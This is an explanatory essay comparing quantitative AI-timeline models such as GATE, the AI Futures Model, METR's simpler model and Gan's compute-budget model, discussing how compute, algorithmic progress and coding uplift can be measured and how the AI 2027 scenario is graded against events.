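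Epoch AI calculates that an H100, a chip that costs about $30,000, performs roughly 10^18 operations a year for each dollar of its price. A billion dollars' worth would perform about 10^27 a year, not counting the cost of the data centre. Faster expansion raises the cost per chip, partly because new chip factories take about two years to build.

The chip stock multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Spending on research raises that efficiency:

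growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency, R is research spending, and θ sets the overall pace. A positive φ means each gain makes the next one harder, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. Hardware follows an equation of the same form, but better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips, whereas better algorithms also help on chips already installed. If chip purchases stopped while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the old chips would lose about a quarter of their capacity in a year, but effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 3 × 0.74 = 2.2.

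The next equation turns training compute into automation:

share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI already automates, C is the training compute behind the best model, C₀ is the amount at which further automation begins, and T is the amount needed to automate every task. With invented values of 10 percent for f₀, 10^28 operations for C₀ and 10^34 for T, each tenfold increase in training compute automates another 15 percent of tasks, so AI can do 55 percent at 10^31 operations. If C₀ and T were only three powers of ten apart, each tenfold increase would automate another 30 percent. Running a model for longer can replace some of the training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, using 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as ten times as much training compute.

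The planner uses the remaining compute to run AI on the automated tasks. GATE measures this in digital workers, the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of a task. Their labour and that of humans then enter a standard production function:

output = A × (combined labour)^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is capital, F is land or natural resources, and A is a constant. Tasks complement one another, so the tasks that only humans can do limit how much the others add to output. For example, suppose AI does half of all tasks with unlimited digital workers, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Combined labour then rises fourfold if all the displaced people move to the other half of the tasks, and only twofold if none of them can. GATE offers both cases. With an exponent of 0.6 on labour, the fourfold rise multiplies output by 4^0.6, or about 2.3, if capital stays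 the same. A storyline in which output rises tenfold at this stage needs another source of growth.

Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which in turn raise output further. GATE's median parameters lead to artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

Some storylines are hard to run in GATE. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how far automation will go, which reduces investment, but the true path still ends with AI doing every task. To model a permanent plateau, a user has to set T too high to reach or put a low ceiling on efficiency. The plateau is then an assumption, so the model can't be used to judge whether it is likely.

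### Three stages and three anchors

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, focuses on how AI speeds up its own development. In the first stage, AI takes over more of the coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, it improves at research taste (choosing experiments well and learning from them) until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. This can lead to superintelligence within months, or progress can slow until more compute is available.

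The same equations apply throughout. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, although they still require chips, and better research taste gets more out of each experiment. Both raise algorithmic efficiency and therefore effective compute, which makes further automation possible. Ideas also become harder to find, which counteracts these gains.

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute the milestone requires. The original version based this estimate on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time people take to do it. The AI Futures Project extrapolated this measure to the length it thought would mark the milestone, but nobody knows what that length is. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered in December 2025 whether a month would be enough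 or a century would be needed. Going from a month to a century takes about ten doublings, so at four months per doubling, the choice between them shifts the predicted date by more than three years.

The date depends even more on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, and the task length becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10 percent more, ten doublings take 64 months. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, in which doublings speed up, the date was 2029. With a constant doubling time, it was 2034.

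The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which introduced the August revision, added two other anchors, coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers) and the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The forecasters extend this relationship, with somewhat slower growth, to the revenue they expect at the milestone. That revenue is a guess, and if revenue grows sixfold a year, an estimate ten times too high delays the forecast date by about 15 months.

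Each forecaster chooses their own weights for the three anchors, and all give uplift the most weight. The anchors produce similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for greater confidence because he chose the parameters before seeing the results. The AI Futures Project acknowledges, however, that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. One of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the results of a simplified uplift calculation before choosing his uplift parameters. The three anchors also share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about future compute, so a mistake there would shift all three dates.

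### Twenty-one months

The simplified uplift calculation has three parameters and fits on one line:

months to the milestone = d × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the formula assumes that the part above 1 doubles every d months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. On these estimates, uplift reaches 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20. It reaches 20 after 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it reaches 20 after about 15 months, or about November 2027.

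The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

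The table shows how many months the formula gives for other inputs:

| Present uplift | Target 20, doubling in 3.5 months | Target 20, doubling in 5 months | Target 32, doubling in 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

The lowest two values of present uplift come from a METR study that METR thinks underestimated the effect, and the highest comes from the Anthropic survey. The choice between them shifts the date by about two and a half years if the doubling time is 5 months. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds only about four months. This low sensitivity to the target is the main advantage of uplift over task length, where uncertainty about the target alone can shift the date by years.

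A reader of the project's blog raised a harder objection, that uplift compares programmers with and without AI, while the milestone depends on what AI can do with no programmers. If AI does 95 percent of the work almost instantly and people have to do the rest, they finish 20 times as fast, but nothing gets finished without them. A company could therefore have an uplift of 20 and still need all its programmers.

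The full model avoids this by calculating the uplift at the milestone from its other assumptions. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and that extra work on one task can slightly offset a shortage of another. Kokotajlo reduced the resulting 32 to 20 for the short formula because the full model does not account for the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people. Readers can easily redo the formula's arithmetic, but the target of 20 makes sense only if they accept the full model's assumptions.

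### Eight parameters or 33

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and two main equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

S is again algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of them. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each gets twice as much human labour as before at 50 percent automation and 100 times as much at 99 percent. Progress speeds up by much less, because research also needs compute. If α is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

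In the second equation, f / (1 − f) rises from 1 to 99 as f goes from 50 to 99 percent, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which gives a factor between about 1,000 and 240 million. The model starts in January 2026 with algorithmic efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year, close to the 12 to 15 that the Centre for Future Generations calculated. If growth stayed at 13-fold a year, going from 50 to 99 percent would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa's simulations also include faster research from automation, slower compute growth after 2029 and lower starting values of f, and their median date for 99 percent is 2032.

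METR chose several assumptions to make progress slower, including that AI never automates all of the research and that extra work on one task can't replace work on another. The date depends mainly on v and on β, which measures how quickly further improvements become harder. Both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

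That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Kwa derived the small model from the AI Futures Model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. The small model is also hard to test against the past, as Kwa concedes, because AI automated little research before 2025.

The criticism of the larger model is more convincing. Kwa found that one of its 33 parameters, which sets whether doublings of task length become easier or harder, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Other changes have also moved the dates by years:

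| What changed | Date before | Date after |
|---|---|---|
| New data in Davidson's model (artificial general intelligence) | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Switch from the model behind *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model (full automation of coding) | 2027 to 2028 | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo's revised inputs, April 2026 (Automated Coder) | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 |
| Lifland's revised inputs, April 2026 (Automated Coder) | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 |

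The two revisions of April 2026 appear in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time of task length, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required task length from three years to one after seeing what a new AI model could do. After these changes, their forecasts were still two years apart, although they used the same forecasting model and data. When a reader remarked in August that their forecasts weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

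One argument for detailed models is that leaving a factor out is also an assumption. The model behind *AI 2027* treated labour as the only input to better algorithms. When the AI Futures Project added compute for experiments, the forecast for the milestone moved about a year later. Modelling diminishing returns properly and expecting smaller early gains from automation added about two more years. The detailed model also has uses that the small one doesn't. It follows progress beyond the Automated Coder, and since August it has simulated the training run of the leading AI model. Users can therefore estimate the effect of a policy that reduces compute. Adding the simulation also made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts, because a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from most algorithmic improvements.

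Kwa agrees that some of this detail is necessary. The AI Futures Project has since moved towards Kwa's position, making uplift its preferred anchor in August after Kwa recommended it over task length in February. A scenario writer can reasonably use the small model to check a date and the large one for a story about takeoff, but whether a model includes the factors in the story matters more than how many parameters it has.

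### One doubtful cell, three answers

In the consistency matrix for compute, algorithms and deployment, one doubtful cross ruled out the combination of accelerating algorithmic progress and flat compute. All three models bear on this pair, but their results conflict.

The cross for METR's model is right as long as the number of researchers also stays flat. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the extra automation increases research output by a factor of at most 2^(α × v), which is 1.18 even with the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges (α = 0.35 and v = 0.67). The same doubling makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β, which is at least 1.23, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Kwa similarly notes that the model can't produce this kind of accelerating growth unless its inputs accelerate.

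The AI Futures Model adds research taste. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. This happened in 38 percent of simulations with Lifland's December 2025 settings, and he has since raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures the research taste of AI systems, also suggests rapid improvement. Since a break in the trend at GPT-5.2, each 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has doubled how much AI gets out of a given amount of compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project assumes a gain of 15 points a year, which would double this amount every 3.7 months.

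GATE also allows algorithmic progress to accelerate while compute stays flat, but for a different reason. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on research spending and doesn't require chips for experiments, so it can accelerate if spending rises fast enough.

A group would keep the cross if it consulted only METR's model and remove it if it used GATE. K, the mark for possible but doubtful, still seems right. The models make the question clearer, because the group can now argue about whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas run out.

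### Customers, rivals and treaties

AI storylines often turn on events that these models leave out. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, covers some of them with a model of a single laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the table, "input" means that the user or modeller sets the factor in advance and nothing else in the model can change it:

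| Factor | GATE | AI Futures Model | METR | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Equation | Input | Input | Input |
| Algorithms | Equation | Equation | Equation | Part of capability |
| Deployment | Equation | Only as revenue | Absent | Equation |
| Safety research | Absent | Absent | Absent | Equation |
| Rivalry | Absent | Absent | Absent | Input, as a deadline |
| Treaties and regulation | Input, as caps or taxes | Assumes no slowdown | Assumes no slowdown | Input, as rules for the laboratory |

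Only GATE determines compute within the model. The other three take it as an input, so neither a loss of investor confidence nor a sales boom can change it. A scenario writer who wants to include a crash in 2028 has to enter lower compute by hand. The model then shows how the crash affects AI progress, but not whether the crash is consistent with the rest of the scenario.

Deployment means something different in each model. In GATE, the planner uses AI for every task it can do profitably, without waiting for firms to reorganize or laws to change. Epoch AI may later add obstacles to deployment, including rules that protect occupations such as law. The British scenarios allow for capable AI that few people use because access is restricted, but GATE can't produce this outcome by itself. METR's model covers only the use of AI in AI research.

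The AI Futures Model also focuses on use inside the company, but its revenue anchor assumes that sales keep pace with capability. If a government restricted sales, revenue would fall behind capability, and anyone still using the anchor would predict a later Automated Coder even if AI's coding ability hadn't changed. The project warns that the anchor ignores how much compute goes to customers and how profitable it is to serve them.

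GATE has one planner and the AI Futures Model follows one leading company, so neither can represent a developer rushing a release because a competitor is close behind. In Gan's model, the rival appears only as a deadline that allows each milestone to arrive at most 12 months late. The rival doesn't speed up when the leader slows down. Treaties are just as hard to represent. A user of GATE can cap the size of training runs, but the model doesn't predict whether governments would agree to the cap or keep to it. Since August, the AI Futures Project has said explicitly that its forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so its dates can't be used for a storyline with a treaty unless the writer first changes the inputs.

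Only Gan's model has an equation for safety research, which builds up knowledge that makes all later AI models less dangerous. In the main example, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit on monthly risk allows. Even with all of the laboratory's compute, safety research would need at least 17.2 months to close that gap, so a storyline in which researchers close it in six months would conflict with the model. But Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured it, so a writer could fairly respond by assuming that safety research is three times as productive.

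The models treat physical limits unevenly. GATE caps computation at about 10^38 operations a year because of the heat that computers give off, but it has no separate limit on electricity, which could matter much sooner. It also leaves out training data. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms and that AI doesn't speed up the design or production of chips.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust the model's results by hand to make up for some of these gaps. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median date for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 to 60 percent. To allow for faster chip production, he also capped the time from the Automated Coder to AI that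 surpasses top experts in nearly all mental work. He drew the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. These corrections are sensible, but outsiders can't derive them from the equations, so the published forecasts are harder to trace than the model.

### What a shared budget catches

A model with a compute budget adds up the demands, so it can catch the kind of chip shortage that the pairwise tests missed earlier. Gan's budget is

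customers + capability research + safety research = 100 percent of compute

At full speed, the laboratory in Gan's example gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. If a storyline raises safety to 25 percent, a minimum the AI Futures Project has suggested, and leaves the other two shares unchanged, the total is 120 percent, even though any two of the shares fit within 100 percent.

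The model can also be used to estimate the effect of taking the 20 percentage points of compute from either capability research or customers. In Gan's example, research speed and the value of services to customers both rise with the square root of compute. If the points come from capability research, its share falls from 50 to 30 percent and it runs at √(30/50), or 77 percent, of its former speed. If they come from customers, whose share falls from 45 to 25 percent, the value of their services falls to √(25/45), or 75 percent, of its former level. The writer can then choose between slower progress and worse service and know roughly how large the change would be, whereas a cross in a matrix would only have ruled out the combination.

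Budgets also change over time, which a matrix for a single period can't show. In Gan's example, compute quadruples every year. A laboratory that spends its first year on safety and then starts capability research can therefore follow the original path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. Rapid research and a large safety programme that are incompatible this year may be compatible next year.

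A model can reveal a conflict over resources only if its budgets cover the competing uses. GATE has separate budgets for money and compute, but its compute budget covers only training and running AI. It would show that a huge training run leaves too few chips for customers, but not that customers and experiments compete for chips, because research in GATE requires only money. The AI Futures Model gives training, experiments and automated coders fixed shares of compute, so growing demand from customers can't take chips away from research. METR's model doesn't divide compute at all and has no customers, so it wouldn't rule out a scenario that counts the same chips for both customers and researchers.

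## Which driver quantities can be observed

A writer who assumes that compute growth will slow in 2028 makes a claim that others can check that year, if someone can measure compute. The closer the scenarios are to each other, the more accurate the measurement has to be.

### How long two paths look alike

The Centre for Future Generations starts the compute curve of its Take-off scenario at growth of 3.5 times a year, Arms Race at 3.25 and Plateau at 2.5. If two paths begin at the same point and keep growing at constant rates g₁ and g₂, then

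years until they differ twofold = ln 2 / ln(g₁ / g₂)

For 3.5 and 2.5 this gives 0.693 / 0.336, or about two years. For 3.5 and 3.25 it gives 0.693 / 0.074, or about nine. Until then, an estimate that is double the true value can make the slower path look like the faster one. If the estimate could also be half the true value, the paths have to differ fourfold before any single estimate can tell them apart, which doubles both waits. The Centre's curves separate a little sooner than this, because growth slows more in Arms Race. By the Centre's written rule, Take-off reaches twice the compute of Arms Race in 2030, six years after their common start.

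A constant error does less harm than a changing one, because the growth rate still comes out right even if every yearly estimate is double the true value. But errors change when companies disclose something new or analysts revise their methods. If each year's estimate is typically off by a factor of two, independently of the others, a trend line through ten annual estimates gives the annual growth factor with a standard error of about 8 percent, roughly the difference between growing 3.5-fold and 3.25-fold a year.

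### Visible data centres, hidden training runs

The world's total compute is the easiest of these quantities to estimate. Chipmakers report their sales, and a large data centre needs permits, power lines and cooling equipment that appear in public records and satellite images. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate the stock of AI chips and the size of individual sites.

These estimates don't show what the chips are doing. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations a year at full speed. At a third of that speed, its owner could spend the year on one training run of 10^27 operations, on ten runs of 10^26, or on serving customers, and the building would look much the same from above. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, released a year earlier,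 though it said secrecy about training compute made a larger run hard to rule out (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

Outside estimates of Claude's training compute were also far too high, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Even in Plateau, the Centre's curve puts the largest run of 2026 at about 2 × 10^27 operations, at least 20 times as much. The curves track the largest run by any company, so the disclosure doesn't refute them, but it suggests that the size of a run has become a poor guide to what a model can do. The Centre's open-weights factor has the same problem, because it counts only models trained with more than 10^27 operations.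 If a developer released the weights of a frontier model trained with less, the factor would still be at "no".

Even the start date of a training run is hard to check. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. It still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already reported a similar delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

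### Algorithms as a remainder

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by dividing the compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance by the compute the developer used. They attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better algorithms.

Errors in estimates of compute therefore cause errors in estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a model from 2024 took 10^27 operations to train and a model from 2026 is equally capable. Outsiders who believe the newer model also took 10^27 will conclude that algorithms did not improve. If it actually took 10^26, algorithms became ten times as efficient. McCandlish's disclosure implies that outsiders made a mistake in this direction about Anthropic, so anyone who relied on the old estimates has probably understated the company's algorithmic progress.

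The division also needs a measure of "equally capable", so effective compute has no definite value until someone chooses one. The AI Futures Project cites this as a reason its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. It also doubts that a single figure for training compute still determines what a model can do.

Estimates of gains in training efficiency depend on the measure used. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2026 when measured by the ability to predict text as well as GPT-2. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of a year's published training recipe and a year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because models trained on different texts can't be compared fairly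 by how well they predict one fixed text. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Part of the gap between the two annual rates may come from scale, since some improvements save more in larger runs. The split between data and recipes also matters for scenarios, because if most "algorithmic" progress comes from data, a court ruling that restricts training data could stall that progress even while researchers were still having good ideas.

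Algorithmic gains can be observed directly when everything else stays fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on standard hardware as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already optimized record. The best two were GPT-5.5, which gained about 1 percent, and Opus 4.8, which gained about 1.5 percent. People spend roughly $2,500 for each percent. These gains can be measured without inferring anything about compute, but they may not carry over from so small a model to large ones. Both AI models have also since had stronger successors.

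### What the loss curves add

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provided another source of data on algorithms. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the correct token rose from 37 percent (e^(−0.99)) to about 47 percent (e^(−0.76)).

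In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A change that large is easy to see, but several explanations fit it. More compute and better algorithms both lower loss, so the curve resembles a measure of effective compute and can't separate the two. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) comments on the METR analysis and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Publishing each model's training compute would separate compute from algorithms, but not human ideas from AI's. Later data may help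 with that, because on gw's account the decline should slow again once the backlog of research runs out, whereas automation should keep it steep. After one year, the gap between the two slopes would amount to 0.134, more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The curve could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. Scores from different companies usually can't be compared, but OpenAI's can be compared with those from Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test text and uses the same tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819.

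Loss leaves out whatever developers do after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. As Faisal reports, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

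| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models' scores differ by 22 points, though their loss is almost the same, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1. Ivanov measured how much progress is not reflected in loss across 19 downloadable reasoning models (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (range 35 to 75 percent) was therefore not reflected in loss. The share for the leading closed models is unknown.

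Scores taken after all the training include that half, but they don't show what caused an improvement either. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports a METR study which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in 2026 as before. The study estimated that AI's help with research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when they first learned to reason at length and coding agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic may have reached the same step a year later. The doubling is about equally likely under both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A second acceleration at OpenAI without a new training method would be evidence for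 automation.

### Revenue, users and uplift

Revenue is the best-documented measure of deployment, particularly for publicly traded companies, which have to publish audited accounts. But revenue is price times quantity, and the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of at least nine a year. If a company's revenue grows tenfold while its prices fall ninefold, its customers would be getting 90 times as much work from AI if they all stayed at the same level of capability. Many move to more expensive models instead, so the actual increase is somewhere between 10 and 90 times and can't be calculated from revenue alone.

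User counts give the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and someone who runs agents all day. Use can be very unequal even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, at list prices, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

Coding uplift is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened without AI. In a trial, researchers decide at random which tasks programmers may do with AI and compare the times. In METR's first such trial, which used tools from early 2025, AI made experienced developers slower. METR thinks the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in its later study is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this bias is likely to grow.

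Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. The reported rise in uplift from 1.25 to 4 among Anthropic's employees also compares two different kinds of average. In the AI Futures Project's notes, the 1.25 is a median from a survey of some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean. If five people report 1, 1.5, 2, 8 and 16, the median is 2 but the geometric mean is 3.3. Surveying heavy users probably raised the first figure, which would understate the rise, while the change of average may have overstated it. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without the individual answers.

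Epoch AI avoided both trials and surveys by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change to Codex, OpenAI's public coding software. By their estimates, 8 percent of working days among 41 core contributors in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2 percent a year earlier. The earlier figure is uncertain because it represents two days out of 101, but the share was also only 0.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The highest estimate for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest, but all three models put the changes in nearly the same order of size, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

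Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler. Any count of code calls for the same caution, because a company can double its code without releasing more products. A storyline in which AI transforms the economy requires both the additional products and people who use them.

### Indicators that wear out

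METR's measure of task length was for years the best-known indicator of progress, but the strongest models have begun to solve nearly all its tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 Pro on its capabilities index ran from 153.0 to 157.2, or less than four months of progress at 15 points a year, so the index was by then much better for dating a scenario.

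Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's test is exhausted only at a 50 percent success threshold, and that requiring 80 or 95 percent would leave plenty of room to measure further progress. A stricter threshold is a sensible but temporary fix. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

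Tests of this kind also use tidy tasks with clear answers. Inside OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. In February, METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate. The models and tasks differ, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a similar gap in data from Google and argues that it is widening. A storyline that mentions "12-hour tasks" should therefore name the test.

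Pretraining loss has a lower limit too, since no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that limit lies. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the limit is 0.6, but only about a sixth if it is 0.3. As models approach the limit, progress will seem to slow even if each small reduction in loss brings a large improvement in ability.

Indicators also change in meaning. METR has updated its set of tasks, so forecasters had to adjust older comparisons. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI sped up research in early 2025, which changes the baseline it uses to measure later progress. An author who wants a gradable scenario can guard against this by naming the version of the test and stating what will replace it if it is no longer usable.

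### What disclosure would repair

Some of these gaps exist only because companies do not share the data. If developers reported the compute used for each model, separating pretraining from later training, outsiders could estimate much more accurately how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. A shared test text would let outsiders compare losses across companies, as Microsoft's score already shows. Repeating the survey with the same questions and publishing the individual answers would cost almost nothing. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require AI companies to track and report how much AI is speeding up their research.

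The companies' own reports still need checking. METR had unusually deep access for its study of Anthropic, but according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Readers can therefore see the conclusion that nothing is about to stop the acceleration of AI R&D, but not the evidence for it. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors in the companies, which would help most with models that only employees can use.

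Disclosed numbers become less reliable once a limit depends on them. OpenAI wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can monitor their models better. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss and can still be arbitrarily capable, and developers might find subtler ways to keep loss high. Developers also can't disclose what nobody has measured, such as how fast Anthropic's programmers would now work without AI.

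Many governance factors need no such estimates. Anyone can check whether Congress has passed the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive wants before a company may use a new frontier model to build the next one. The treaty's text and list of signatories would show whether the Centre for Future Generations' safety agreement exists. Whether a developer has released a model's weights is just as easy to observe, once the compute threshold is removed from the definition. The date a law enters into force is known exactly, and researchers can use it to distinguish between two scenarios as soon as the law takes effect. Secret government projects and compliance with a treaty are harder to observe.

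## Grading AI scenarios against events

Few AI scenarios contain enough dates and figures for anyone to grade them. The best test so far is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over its programming and then its research. During 2027, full automation of coding leads to superintelligence. The project has compared the story with events twice, in February and August 2026.

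### Reality at 65 percent

The method has four steps. The forecasters write a concrete story, wait, and check whether events have left the path altogether. If they haven't, the forecasters estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story and shift the remaining dates to match. That relative speed is the pace multiplier:

pace multiplier = speed of real progress / speed of progress in the story

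One way to calculate the multiplier is to divide the time an event took in the story by the time it took in reality. In the story, leading AI companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so these rounded dates give a multiplier of a third. Eli Lifland mentions in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the project's own figure was 44 percent.

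The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions, with these main results:

| Measure | In the story | In reality | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Behind |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
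| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | A published curve | Slower growth | 0.66, or 1.04 against a corrected curve |
| Speed-up of AI software research | A rising estimate | A lower estimate | 0.17 |
| Compute | Several figures | Mostly as predicted | On pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

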